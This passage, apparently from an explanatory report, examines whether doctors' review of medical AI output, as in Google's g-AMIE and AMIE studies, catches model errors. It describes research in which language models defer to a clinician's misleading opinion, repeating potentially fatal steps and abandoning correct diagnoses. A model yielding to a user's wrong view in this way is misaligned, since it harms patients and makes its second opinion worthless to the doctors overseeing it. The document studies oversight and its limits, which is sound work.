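Doctors already supervise and take responsibility for the medical work of doctors in training, nurse practitioners (nurses with advanced training who can diagnose and treat) and physician assistants, who do similar work and are called physician associates in Britain. Vedadi and colleagues modelled their oversight of AI on this supervision, but they found no standard method to copy.

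In the United States, doctors' oversight of other clinicians depends on the state and the role. Some nurse practitioners work without a doctor's involvement and answer to a professional board. Others have a written agreement with a doctor that defines what they may do, and the doctor may audit their charts or prescriptions. Under direct supervision, a doctor delegates particular tasks and monitors them more closely.

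The method of oversight can vary even within one clinic. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes a Boston practice whose nurse practitioners treat patients without direct oversight from a senior doctor. Its residents (doctors in training) took part in the study only if an attending physician (the senior doctor on duty) oversaw the final plan for each visit.

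Few of these arrangements amount to clinician approval. The closest is a rule in some workplaces that a doctor must co-sign the prescriptions, tests or referrals that a nurse practitioner or junior doctor proposes. Vedadi and colleagues extend the co-signature to every diagnosis and recommendation, so g-AMIE works under a tighter rule than many nurse practitioners do. The tighter rule makes sense because a model, unlike a nurse practitioner, has no licence to lose. A doctor who works beside a nurse practitioner for a year also learns which of her judgements need checking, but a developer can change a model overnight, which could make that kind of knowledge out of date.

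Supervision of trainees is also meant to teach them. A resident should write a better plan after an attending corrects the last one, but a doctor's edits to a model's draft don't by themselves improve the model's later drafts.

### How g-AMIE works

g-AMIE is a guardrailed version of AMIE, Google's research system for medical conversations. It interviews the patient by text chat without giving any advice, and a doctor reviews the case afterwards. Vedadi and colleagues call this asynchronous oversight because the doctor and the patient don't have to be online at the same time.

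The interview has three phases. Suppose that the 68-year-old with the eGFR of 38 types in her question about metformin.

1. g-AMIE takes a general history, covering her main complaint, other symptoms, past illnesses, family and medications. Before each question it updates a summary of what it knows, and uses the summary to decide what to ask next. It moves on when it has enough for a first list of possible diagnoses, or when it reaches a limit on the number of turns.
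2. It asks questions that help to separate the diagnoses on its list. It might ask whether she has been vomiting or drinking too little, to check for dehydration. It revises the list after each answer.
3. It summarises what she has told it, asks her to correct any mistakes and invites questions. It then tells her that a doctor will receive the transcript.

Patients often want an answer during the interview, and a model trained to be helpful may give one. Google therefore added a second AI agent that screens each reply before the patient sees it. If this agent detects individual medical advice, it rewrites the reply, making up to three attempts per turn. Its instructions define individual advice and give many examples. The developers refined these instructions using dialogues that medical students had labelled.

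One actor asked whether the problem could be something serious, like cancer. g-AMIE acknowledged the worry and declined to discuss specific possibilities, as the rule requires, but a real patient would have stayed frightened until a doctor reviewed the case. If the screening agent applied its definition strictly, it would also have to remove a sentence telling the 68-year-old to have her foot examined today.

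After the interview, a third agent writes a note in a format that doctors have used since the 1960s. The note covers what the patient reports, then measurements and test results, then the likely diagnosis and its alternatives, and finally a plan for tests, treatment and follow-up. The agent writes the parts in that order so that it bases its conclusions on the facts it has already recorded. It then drafts a message to the patient.

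The doctor reviews all this on a screen called the clinician cockpit, which Google designed with the help of ten outpatient physicians. The transcript is on the left, the note in the middle and the draft message on the right. The doctor can edit the note and the message, and then either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. The transcript lets the doctor check the note. If the 68-year-old mentioned her foot and the note left it out, the doctor could find the omission only by reading the transcript.

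At K Health, an American online clinic, a chatbot also interviews the patient and suggests diagnoses and treatments, but the clinician who reads the transcript then deals with the patient directly. That clinician can ask questions the chatbot didn't ask, whereas a doctor using g-AMIE has to request another consultation to do so.

### The study with patient actors

Vedadi and colleagues tested the system with a method from medical school exams, in which actors play patients from scripts. Each of the 60 scripts had a known diagnosis and a list of correct next steps. Under UK guidance, physician associates are expected to handle the conditions in half of the scripts by themselves, but not those in the other half. An actor played each script three times by text chat, once with g-AMIE and once with a clinician from each of two control groups.

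One control group consisted of 20 early-career primary care doctors with a median of 4.5 years' experience. The other had ten nurse practitioners, with a median of eight years' experience, and ten physician assistants, with a median of six. Both groups followed g-AMIE's rules. They interviewed the patient without giving individual advice, then wrote a note and a draft message for someone else to approve.

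Another 20 primary care doctors with supervisory experience then reviewed the cases in the cockpit. They had a median of 12 years in practice and were told to act as if they would be responsible for the patient's outcome. They did not know whether a person or a machine had done the interview, though some may have guessed because g-AMIE's notes were much longer than the others. Finally, 19 more doctors rated the interviews, the notes before and after editing, and the reviewing doctors' decisions.

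| Share of the 60 scenarios | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview withheld individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Correct diagnosis at the top of the list | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Reviewing doctor accepted the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Raters gave the overall result a favourable score | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

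The figures on withheld advice depend on one rater's opinion of each conversation, so the clear violations are more informative. The rater found no definite advice in g-AMIE's interviews, but found some in 5% of interviews by nurse practitioners and physician assistants and in 15% of interviews by doctors. Before any reviewer had seen the case, one doctor told a pregnant patient on epilepsy medication that it was important to adjust the dose.

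g-AMIE also asked about more of the warning signs that the examiners had listed for each script, at 64.2% against 40.0% and 51.7% in the control groups. Nobody scored well on treatment plans. An AI rater, which also produced the diagnostic scores in the table, found that g-AMIE's plans covered only 38.5% of the correct next steps, and the human groups' plans covered about a third. A system with this profile might correctly tell the 68-year-old's doctor that her kidney function has fallen, and still forget to propose a second blood test.

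Approval took a doctor about 40% less time than a full consultation. The consultations used for comparison were typed, in an earlier Google study, and most doctors talk faster than they type, so the saving against an ordinary appointment could be much smaller. The figure also excludes the time a real patient would wait for a doctor to open the case. Doctors took slightly longer to review g-AMIE's cases than the control groups' cases, probably because there was more to read.

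Vedadi and colleagues warn against reading the results as a contest between AI and clinicians. The control groups were doing an unfamiliar job by text, without special training. Medical schools teach doctors to link their questions to a diagnosis, so being told to withhold the diagnosis may have disrupted their reasoning. The researchers suggest that this kind of interview came more naturally to the nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who also had more experience. Sixty scripts played by actors are also a poor sample of real practice, since each actor has a settled diagnosis and prepared answers. Google's parent company, Alphabet, funded the study and employed all its authors.

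These problems affect the comparison with humans more than they affect the result that matters most for oversight, which is whether g-AMIE's drafts improved after a doctor reviewed them.

### What the reviewing doctors' edits did

The raters judged that editing improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in only four of the 60 scenarios and made them worse in 13 (21.7%). Editing improved the human groups' diagnoses more often, in 12 of the early-career doctors' cases and ten of the nurse practitioners' and physician assistants' cases.

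Part of the difference may be statistical, because g-AMIE's drafts were right more often to begin with, and a draft that is already right can only stay the same or get worse. The type of edit may matter too. The reviewing doctors often shortened g-AMIE's long notes, for example by deleting its reasons for the diagnosis, and a rater might well prefer the fuller version. Some of the doctors were also thinking about billing, or about the next doctor to read the record, while the raters may have had other purposes. None of the reviewing doctors had specific training for the task.

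The raters judged that the reviewing doctor had made the right decision in only half of g-AMIE's cases. In another 43.3% they thought the doctor had not edited the patient's message appropriately, and in the remaining 6.7% that the case contained too little information. The reviewing doctors saw no clinically significant reason to change the message in 55% of scenarios. Some of this is probably ordinary disagreement between doctors, because neither the reviewers nor the raters could find out what would have happened to the patient. But if experienced doctors disagree this often about whether an approval was sound, a doctor's approval is weak evidence that the advice was good.

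The reviewing doctors did better at correcting facts. About 12.5% of g-AMIE's notes included something the patient had not said or misreported something the patient had said, a rate similar to that of the human groups. In one case, g-AMIE missed the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen, so it rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely than it should have. Vedadi and colleagues found that the reviewing doctors consistently corrected this sort of mistake. Doctors can check a fact against the transcript, but they can't settle a doubtful diagnosis from the information on the screen. Editing also tended to improve the follow-up arrangements, but it made the choice of tests worse.

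Judging approval only by the average effect of edits would miss some of its possible benefits. The reviewing doctors declined to send g-AMIE's message in four scenarios, and a refusal can protect a patient without improving the text. Approval might also be useful for stopping a rare dangerous draft, which may not appear in 60 cases. The 13 worsened diagnoses are evidence against requiring a doctor to approve everything, but they aren't enough to decide the question without an estimate of how often approval prevents serious harm.

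Vedadi and colleagues later interviewed seven of the reviewing doctors. The doctors preferred g-AMIE's cases to those of the human groups but found that reviewing and editing took significant effort. They also wanted more ways to escalate a case and to contact the patient directly. The cockpit let them approve a message or request another consultation. Neither option helps much when a patient's foot may be infected and the sensible response is to telephone the patient and get her seen that day.

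### AMIE with real patients in a Boston clinic

The first clinic study of AMIE used a different form of oversight, in which no clinician approved the system's advice before the patient read it. Brodeur and colleagues ran the study from April to November 2025 at a primary care practice of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, using a newer version of AMIE. After the interview, AMIE gave patients a list of possible diagnoses and, if they asked, next steps to discuss with their doctor. Although it worded these tentatively, they were individual advice by the definition Google had used for g-AMIE.

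Instead, a doctor watched every conversation live. The patients had already booked an urgent care appointment and chatted with AMIE up to five days beforehand, sharing their screen over a video call. One of seven supervising physicians followed the chat, out of the patient's sight, and had instructions to interrupt for any of four reasons:

- an immediate risk of harm to the patient or someone else;
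- serious distress caused by the conversation;
- potential for clinical harm in what AMIE or the patient had written;
- a request from the patient to stop.

When the chat ended, the supervisor talked to the patient and corrected any errors. The doctor who would see the patient then received the transcript and a summary. After the first ten patients, the hospital's researchers stopped recruiting until they had checked that the supervision was working.

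Of 114 patients who started, 100 finished the conversation and 98 of those attended their appointment. The supervisors never had to stop a chat. This is reassuring, but with only 100 conversations, the true rate of chats that need stopping could still be as high as about 3%. The patients were also a fairly low-risk group. Clinic staff had already sent emergencies elsewhere, and the study excluded pregnant patients, mental health problems and people without a laptop or desktop computer. Nobody in the study needed to go to an emergency department, so it could not test whether AMIE would send such a patient there. Patients knew that a doctor was watching, which may have changed how they behaved.

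In the version of the study that Brodeur and colleagues released in March 2026, supervisors stepped in with remarks three times. One asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, another explained when the patient should seek emergency care, and a third corrected AMIE when it described a past operation as upcoming. *The Lancet* published the study that October (Schaekermann, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*, 2026). *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (Live Well News, 2026), which covers the published version, reports that supervisors corrected or added information in up to six chats.

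A doctor rated one conversation "somewhat harmful", according to Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs*, because AMIE had listed a possible cancer and made the patient anxious. Live supervision is badly suited to preventing this, since the supervisor reads the message when the patient does and can only reassure her afterwards. Under clinician approval, a doctor could have reworded the message or saved the subject for the appointment. But the patient would have had to wait for the doctor's review, as would every patient whose list contained nothing alarming.

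To check AMIE's diagnoses, three doctors read each patient's records eight weeks after the visit and decided what the problem had been. AMIE's list of up to seven possible diagnoses included theirs, or one very close to it, in 90% of cases. It was in the top three in 75% and first in 56%. That 56% is well below the 81.7% that g-AMIE achieved with actors, though the two figures are not strictly comparable. Real patients had no scripted answer, and AMIE could neither examine them nor see their records. In 52 of the 98 cases, no test had confirmed the final diagnosis, so AMIE's score depended on agreement with a clinician's opinion.

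Raters who did not know the source found no significant difference between AMIE and the clinic's clinicians in the quality of their diagnoses or in the safety and appropriateness of their treatment plans. The clinicians' plans were more practical and more cost-effective. Unlike AMIE, the clinicians had an examination and the patient's records to work from. They had also received AMIE's transcript, so their diagnoses were not fully independent of AMIE's. The study withheld AMIE's treatment plans from patients and clinicians, so nobody acted on them.

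In 16 of the 60 surveys that clinicians returned after a visit, they reported that they had not had a chance to look at the transcript or summary beforehand. The true share may be higher, since nearly four in ten surveys were never returned. Much of the problem was practical, because AMIE ran separately from the clinic's record system and research staff had to email each transcript. Better software should help, but a busy clinic that required approval could face the same problem. Advice would then either wait for a doctor or go out after one had approved it without reading it.

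The clinic also had trouble deciding who should get the transcript. When a resident saw the patient, the research team sent it to the resident rather than the attending physician who oversaw the plan, because residents there work with different attendings from case to case. A hospital that introduced clinician approval would have to decide whether the advice must be approved by the attending, who has the authority, or by the resident, who has met the patient.

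Doctors who read the transcript found it helpful in 33 of 44 visits, and in 57% of them they thought it had probably or definitely changed what they did. The supervisors warned that doctors might rely on it too much or fixate on AMIE's first suggestion.

A doctor watched each conversation from beginning to end, and another clinician then saw the patient. That much work is reasonable in a first study, but asynchronous approval is meant to avoid it. Victoria Tzortziou Brown, president of the Royal College of GPs, told Hits Radio that the study cannot show how safe the approach would be without such close supervision. The paper also states that the evidence does not yet support autonomous use for diagnosis, triage or treatment. The evidence doesn't directly support clinician approval either, because doctors in the g-AMIE study approved advice for actors, and the real patients in the Boston study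 received their advice without approval.

In *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*, Schaekermann and Chen (2026) announced that Google would work with Included Health, an American health care provider, to compare Google's AI with standard practice among consenting patients across the country. Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* describes the trial as ongoing. The trial could show whether patients do as well with the AI as with standard practice. To measure what a doctor's approval adds, researchers would also have to vary the oversight, for instance by having doctors approve the advice before some patients receive it and review it afterwards for others.

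## Whether reviewing clinicians catch a model's mistakes

A doctor's approval protects a patient only if the doctor notices when the advice is wrong. In the g-AMIE study, the reviewing doctors' edits worsened more of the model's diagnoses than they improved, but the researchers had not planted any mistakes. In trials where researchers did plant mistakes, doctors missed many of them, even with training and plenty of time.

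### What a reviewer needs

Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a commentary by Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen, who argue that involving a clinician provides meaningful oversight only if the clinician has knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and a practical way to intervene. Someone who reviews a finished draft also needs the evidence behind the advice and a judgement that doesn't come from the model.

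Suppose a doctor is reviewing a draft reply to the 68-year-old who asked about her metformin. A meaningful review would require:

- competence, so that she knows the dose limits and knows that the model saw only one kidney result;
- access to the evidence, meaning the two photographs and the patient's own words as well as the model's summary;
- time to read all this and look up anything she doubts;
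- authority to reject the draft, order a blood test or call the patient in;
- an independent judgement, so that she has some idea of what she would advise before she accepts the model's answer.

A doctor can approve a draft when none of these conditions holds, and the patient's record will look the same.

### How NOHARM measures harm

How hard the reviewer's job is depends on the kinds of mistakes the model makes. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) measures these mistakes with a test built from real requests for specialist advice. The July 2026 version has 100 cases and 1,000 variants of them.

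The cases come from electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care, in which a primary care doctor writes to a specialist about a patient and the specialist answers from the records. Unlike exam questions, these requests often omit important details and include irrelevant ones. The researchers chose ten cases from each of ten specialties and altered details such as ages and lab values to protect patients' privacy. For each case, specialists picked ten changes that should not affect the advice, such as an extra item in the medical history.

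Next, the researchers needed a list of things a doctor might do in each case. Eight language models proposed both good and bad actions, and physicians merged the duplicates, which left 4,249. Three doctors, at least two of them specialists, rated each action independently on a nine-point scale:

| Rating | Meaning | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| 7 to 9 | A doctor should do this | Omission, if the advice leaves it out |
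| 4 to 6 | Uncertain | None |
| 1 to 3 | A doctor should not do this | Commission, if the advice recommends it |

Leaving out an action rated 9, the top of the scale, or recommending one rated 1, the bottom, could cause severe harm. An error counts as severe only if all three doctors rated it so. For actions that were clearly right or clearly wrong, the three ratings fell within two points of each other 95.5% of the time. A language model compares each piece of advice with the list of rated actions. Its grading agreed with the physicians' about as well as the physicians agreed with one another.

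In one case, a woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, an immunotherapy drug, and wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised holding the next dose, contacting her oncologist and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, advised going ahead with a slower infusion and drugs to prevent another reaction. Both answers sounded competent, and a reviewer who didn't know the guidance on this drug might have approved either.

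### How often the advice could cause severe harm

The main comparison covered 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical literature and guidelines before answering. The advice contained a potentially severe error in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, and the clinical tools had the lowest rates. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, so the worst system removed only about a third of that risk and the best removed over nine-tenths. Doing nothing is a weak baseline, though, because each patient already had a doctor who had noticed a problem and asked for help.

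More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, in which the systems left out a test, treatment or follow-up that the patient needed. They seldom recommended anything very dangerous.

Wu and colleagues caution that these percentages are scores on a chosen set of cases and don't predict how many patients would come to harm. The scoring assumes that somebody follows the advice as if it were complete. The grader was also strict, and often counted an action as missing if the advice only implied it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a model (or a doctor) may not treat as part of the answer. Some of the 80% therefore reflects how the researchers defined a complete answer, although requiring all three raters to agree on a severe rating limits this problem.

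Every model did worse on the variants than on the original cases, although the correct advice had not changed. This makes a reviewer's past experience with a model less useful than experience with a human colleague. A doctor who has seen a model answer five questions about metformin well can't assume that it will answer a sixth well if that question also mentions an old knee operation.

### Why a missing recommendation is hard to see

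If a draft tells the 68-year-old to stay on 2,000 mg a day, the reviewing doctor can check that advice against the drug label. But nothing prompts the doctor to think about the patient's foot if the draft never mentions it. To find the gap, the doctor has to work out what a full answer would contain and compare the draft with that, which is most of the work the draft was supposed to save. A draft with six sensible recommendations also looks finished. Wu and colleagues similarly argue that an incomplete answer from a system people trust looks just like a complete one.

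This doctor has a chance of catching the problem if she opens the photograph of the wound. If the patient had not uploaded it and the model had never asked about her feet, even a perfect reading of the material would not reveal the problem. To find it, the doctor would have to know that people with diabetes need foot checks, notice that nobody had asked, and contact the patient. A checklist could cover predictable gaps like this one, but it would help less with unusual cases, where the reviewer also has the least experience.

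### Doctors who left out good suggestions

Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised study to find out how much AI helps doctors with the NOHARM cases. The 101 participants were fully qualified American physicians in general fields, mostly internal medicine, family medicine and emergency medicine. Each wrote a plan for six cases, two under each of three conditions:

- conventional resources, such as web searches and reference works, with no AI tools;
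- a chat window with GPT-5.4, the strongest model at the time under the study's instructions;
- any resource they liked, including chatbots and commercial clinical AI.

The researchers graded the plans the same way as the models' advice. A plan scores higher for including actions the patient needs and lower for including harmful ones. A severe error counts 24 times as much as a mild one.

Doctors scored modestly higher in both conditions that allowed AI. The gap was wider between doctors who used AI and those who didn't, but this comparison wasn't randomised. Doctors chose whether to use AI, so the two groups may have differed in skill or had different cases. Even with AI help, the doctors scored below many AI systems working alone.

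The chat transcripts indicate that this may be because doctors who used GPT-5.4 exchanged an average of only 1.8 messages with it per case and often left appropriate actions it had suggested out of their plans. If they had added everything it recommended, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the doctors' own plans or GPT-5.4's advice, so the doctors had evidently thought of useful things that GPT-5.4 had missed. This is some of the best evidence for keeping a doctor involved, although the combined plans were hypothetical.

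Automation bias can't explain this result, because these doctors used too little of the advice. They also wrote their plans from scratch, whereas a reviewing clinician starts from a finished draft. Clinician approval might therefore preserve more of the model's useful suggestions, since a reviewer would have to delete a good recommendation to lose it. But reviewers might be less likely to add what the model had missed, because they don't have to write their own plans.

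*AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions, summarises three earlier trials that found a similar pattern. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning. In their 2025 trial, doctors with GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care but took longer, and did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone. Everett and colleagues found in 2026 that AI improved doctors' diagnoses, but doctors with AI were again not clearly better than the AI alone.

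*Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) points out that such results contradict an old principle of medical informatics, that a person working with a computer does better than either alone. It also notes that many of the doctors in these studies had never used an advanced language model, so practice might narrow the gap. The tasks were also written cases, which leave out examining a patient and most of what follows the examination.

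### Trials that planted errors

Average scores can't show whether a doctor would resist a particular mistake. Some researchers therefore deliberately put errors into the advice, so they know where the doctor should disagree.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on language models that included how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations alongside ordinary references. Half received the recommendations as GPT-4o had written them. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. About 70% of participants chose to use ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers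 Clinicians Wrong*.

Doctors given unaltered advice ranked the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for doctors whose advice was flawed in three of six cases. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 18.3 percentage points. These averages understate the effect of a single error because they include the second group's three cases with sound advice. If that group did as well as the first on those three cases, it got only about 62% right where the advice was wrong.

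The trial had no group working without ChatGPT, so part of the gap may come from doctors losing good advice rather than following bad advice. Only following bad advice is automation bias. The distinction hardly matters to a patient, but it affects the remedy, because warning doctors about errors cannot replace help they needed.

A trial described in Neely (2026), *A human in the loop is not a control*, tested whether doctors notice when an AI tool becomes less reliable. Researchers gave 48 physicians an AI that helped classify heart sounds, then lowered its accuracy in steps from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally zero. The doctors' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only 12.5% of them volunteered that the AI had got worse, and only 37.5% said so when asked directly. The trial was a laboratory task on one skill, and 38% of the participants were still in training. Few real systems fail so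 abruptly, but an abrupt failure should be easier to notice than a gradual one, so this last limitation does little to weaken the finding.

In a third study, the errors were the model's own. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 dermatology physicians answer 16 written questions each. The physicians then saw an answer from CORA, a system that cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports, and could revise their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. After seeing CORA's answers, they corrected 110 wrong responses and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

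On 48 occasions the physician had been right and CORA was wrong. The physicians kept their correct answer in 64.6% of these cases. They did so in 23 of 25 cases when none of the cited sources seemed to support CORA's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one did. This difference is very large, though the numbers are small.

The American exemption for decision support relies on letting a doctor review the basis for a recommendation, but a source that appears to back a wrong answer can make the doctor more confident in it. Removing citations would be a poor solution, because they also helped physicians who had started with the wrong answer. These physicians adopted a correct answer from CORA 76.9% of the time when a source seemed to support it, and 34% of the time otherwise. Other kinds of explanation also have a mixed record. *AI Consilium* cites a randomised study by Jabbour and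 colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

In all three studies, doctors reached or kept the right answer in roughly six out of ten cases where the AI was wrong. The figures are similar partly by coincidence, since the first is an estimate, the heart-sound figure may include lucky guesses, and the third counts only physicians whose initial answer was right. All three figures fall well short of the reliability people usually expect of a safety check.

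Finding every false statement in a text is harder than arriving at the right diagnosis. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) reports a September study in which junior clinicians looked for hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) in medical information from GPT-4o. They caught 15.8% of the hallucinations, and 13% of the clinicians caught none. The clinicians did no better when the stakes for the patient were higher. More experienced doctors would probably catch more, but hospitals often give this checking to junior staff.

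The best result comes from specialists who could inspect the evidence themselves. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial of software that reads slides of lung tissue. The displayed answer was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and the researchers counted only 12 in which adopting the wrong answer made a pathologist less accurate. The pathologists were experts with the slide in front of them, whereas a doctor reading a model's summary of an interview has a second-hand account. Images bring problems of their own, but this trial suggests that good review depends heavily on the reviewer's competence and access to the evidence.

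The planted-error trials may overstate how well reviewers catch mistakes. Half of the altered group's cases contained an error, so a careful doctor had several chances to become suspicious. With the best system in NOHARM, a doctor would see a potentially severe error in only about one in 34 cases, and could easily become less alert in between.

### Warnings that point to the doubtful cases

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a way to make doctors more alert. They randomised 72 physicians with AI training, who each assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the six recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

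One group of doctors saw only the recommendations, while the other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks and, for each case, an accuracy score and a traffic light. The accuracy score was the average of ratings from three language models of different families. Doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit could be slight or quite large.

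The idea is sensible because it directs a doctor's limited time to the cases that need it. Its weakness is that a green light gives the doctor another reason not to look for an omission that all the models share. For example, three models might all fail to mention that a diabetic patient's feet need checking. People wrote the errors in this trial, and other models may detect those more easily than the omissions that models produce by themselves.

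Wu and colleagues found that a model's review can improve another model's advice if the final reviewer is a strong model. Combinations of models from different companies did better than a model reviewing its own work, probably because they make somewhat different mistakes. This check costs little and could run on every draft, which might leave the reviewing clinician with fewer errors to find.

### How a doctor's opinion steers the model

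A common proposal for protecting independent judgement is to have doctors commit to an answer before they see the AI's, which psychologists call cognitive forcing. It did not help in the heart-sound trial. During the final stage, when the AI was always wrong, doctors who formed a view first were right 52% of the time, against 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Each group was small, so this isn't strong evidence that forming a view first does harm. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, AI advice improved diagnosis whether it came before or after the doctor's own assessment.

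The order in which the doctor and the model give their opinions also affects the model. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, a study from Stanford and Microsoft, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when a doctor tells a language model what they think before asking for its opinion. They used 61 case records published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* to test eight models in 21 variants, which differed in how much the model reasoned before answering, and ran each case 20 times.

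The researchers first gave each model only the case, and it listed possible diagnoses and next steps. They then gave it the same case with a clinician's opinion attached and an instruction to do its own analysis. The opinion was either an expert's, which included the correct diagnosis, or a misleading one, which omitted it and recommended steps that an inexperienced doctor might plausibly choose, some of them dangerous. The researchers supplied these opinions, so no doctor was typing to the model in real time.

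The models' answers shifted towards whatever they had read. When the models had read the expert's opinion, the share of runs in which at least three diagnoses matched the clinician's rose from 65.8% to 93.5%, and the share for next steps rose from 20.3% to 53.8%. The correct diagnosis also appeared on the models' lists more often, by an average of 20.4 percentage points, but some of that improvement came from copying the answer the expert had supplied.

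The misleading opinion lowered the rate of correct diagnoses by an average of 5.4 points. The effect varied widely between models, from a fall of 29.8 points for GPT-4o to no fall for Gemini 3 Pro on its high reasoning setting. Of the misleading steps that clinicians had rated as potentially fatal, GPT-4o repeated 77.8% in at least one run, and Gemini 3 Pro on the high setting repeated 11.1%.

A second opinion is valuable because the second person makes different mistakes. Suppose a doctor misses a diagnosis in 20% of cases, and a model working independently also misses it in 20%. Both would then miss it in only 4% of cases (0.2 × 0.2). If the model follows the doctor instead, both will miss it in 20%, and the doctor will be reassured by what looks like a second opinion. For instance, the 68-year-old's doctor might write that the low eGFR is probably just age and ask whether the current dose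 is fine. If the model agrees, she can't tell whether it analysed the case or just repeated her conclusion.

A model that resists a clinician's wrong suggestions may resist correct ones too. Lopez and colleagues also had simulated clinicians argue with the models about the diagnosis. When a clinician argued for a plausible wrong answer, GPT-4o gave up a correct diagnosis 97% of the time. The versions of GPT-5 with more reasoning did so only about 6% to 7% of the time, but when they were wrong, they accepted the right diagnosis from a clinician in only 26% to 28% of cases. GPT-5 already has successors, including the GPT-5.4 that doctors used in the NOHARM trial, so these figures may not describe the models that hospitals now buy. A hospital would have to test its own model to see how often it gives up correct diagnoses and how often it rejects valid corrections.

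One simple remedy was to add a statement that the clinician was not confident in their reasoning. This recovered most or all of the lost diagnoses in the three models the researchers tried it on, but it was less reliable against the most dangerous suggestions, especially with GPT-5. Another remedy was to run the model 20 times and keep only the steps that appeared in more than half of the runs. This reduced the average rate at which the models repeated potentially fatal steps from 32.1% to 5.3%. It also removed 20.5% of the helpful steps, which is a serious drawback because most severe errors are already omissions.

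For models that readily change their answers to match the doctor's view, Lopez and colleagues recommend that the doctor ask the model first and share her own view afterwards. This keeps the model's answer independent, but she sees it before she has formed her own view. She could instead write down her view where the model can't see it, then ask a neutral question, such as what dose the patient should take given these results. This takes longer but keeps her view from influencing the model's answer. It might also keep the model's answer from influencing her, though the heart-sound trial gives some reason to doubt that.

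### Time to check

Doctors in the Pakistani trial had an average of twelve and a half minutes per case, far longer than a doctor hurrying through a queue of drafts would spend. They still made many more mistakes when the advice was wrong. Extra time alone therefore doesn't guarantee a good review, and doctors with less time seem very unlikely to do better.

Ashoo, a physician, divides verifying an AI answer into three steps. The doctor checks that the sources exist and contain what the model attributes to them, that the model has interpreted them correctly, and that its conclusion follows from the evidence and suits this patient. The first step is quick. For the metformin question, the doctor opens the drug label and finds the passage on eGFR. The last step can require the doctor to redo the whole analysis, including checking whether the low reading is new and whether the foot is infected.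 Ashoo asks why anyone would use the AI if checking its answer takes as much thought as answering the question.

Doctors may not need to check everything so thoroughly, but somebody then has to choose which checks to skip. Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026), in *Who's really in the loop?*, argue that in practice time pressure, automation bias and institutional constraints often determine what gets checked, and review turns into cursory approval. In the Boston study of AMIE, some clinicians had no chance to look at the transcript before the visit. A hospital that expects AI to save doctors time, and also expects them to check its output carefully, may be failing to subtract the time that checking takes.

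### Loss of skill

A reviewer's competence can also decline. *The Current Status and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence in Bladder Cancer* warns that long reliance on AI may weaken clinical judgement and practical ability, particularly among trainees. *Clinician in the AI Loop*, by Hardian Health, a consultancy that advises makers of medical AI, compares this with the decline in doctors' use of the stethoscope. It cautions that doctors may lose basic skills before the new tools are good enough to make those skills unnecessary.

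Loss of skill differs from automation bias because a doctor who has lost the skill may check properly and still miss an error, while one with automation bias could have found it by checking properly. The remedies also differ, since a warning about a possible error helps only a doctor who knows how to respond to it.

Trials that last an afternoon can't detect a gradual decline in doctors' unaided skills. Researchers would need to test doctors without AI before and after months of using it, and compare them with similar doctors who had not used it, since skills also change for other reasons. They would also need to study trainees separately, because a resident who has always started from a model's draft may never have learned skills that an experienced doctor can forget, such as how to reason through a falling eGFR. A rule requiring clinician approval depends on there continuing to be enough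 doctors who can do the work unaided, and daily use of the model might reduce their number.

### Whether the clinician is a failsafe

Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue in *Clinician in the loop* (*The BMJ*, 2026) that a clinician's review cannot serve as a reliable failsafe. They say that the FDA, the EU and the WHO all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them. Under this arrangement, doctors who already have too little time and attention have to supervise software whose workings they can't inspect, and judge whether its output suits each patient. This is safe only if doctors can reliably detect the software's errors while caring for patients. Toro-Tobon and colleagues consider that assumption fragile, and argue that relying on it moves responsibility for safety from developers to doctors.

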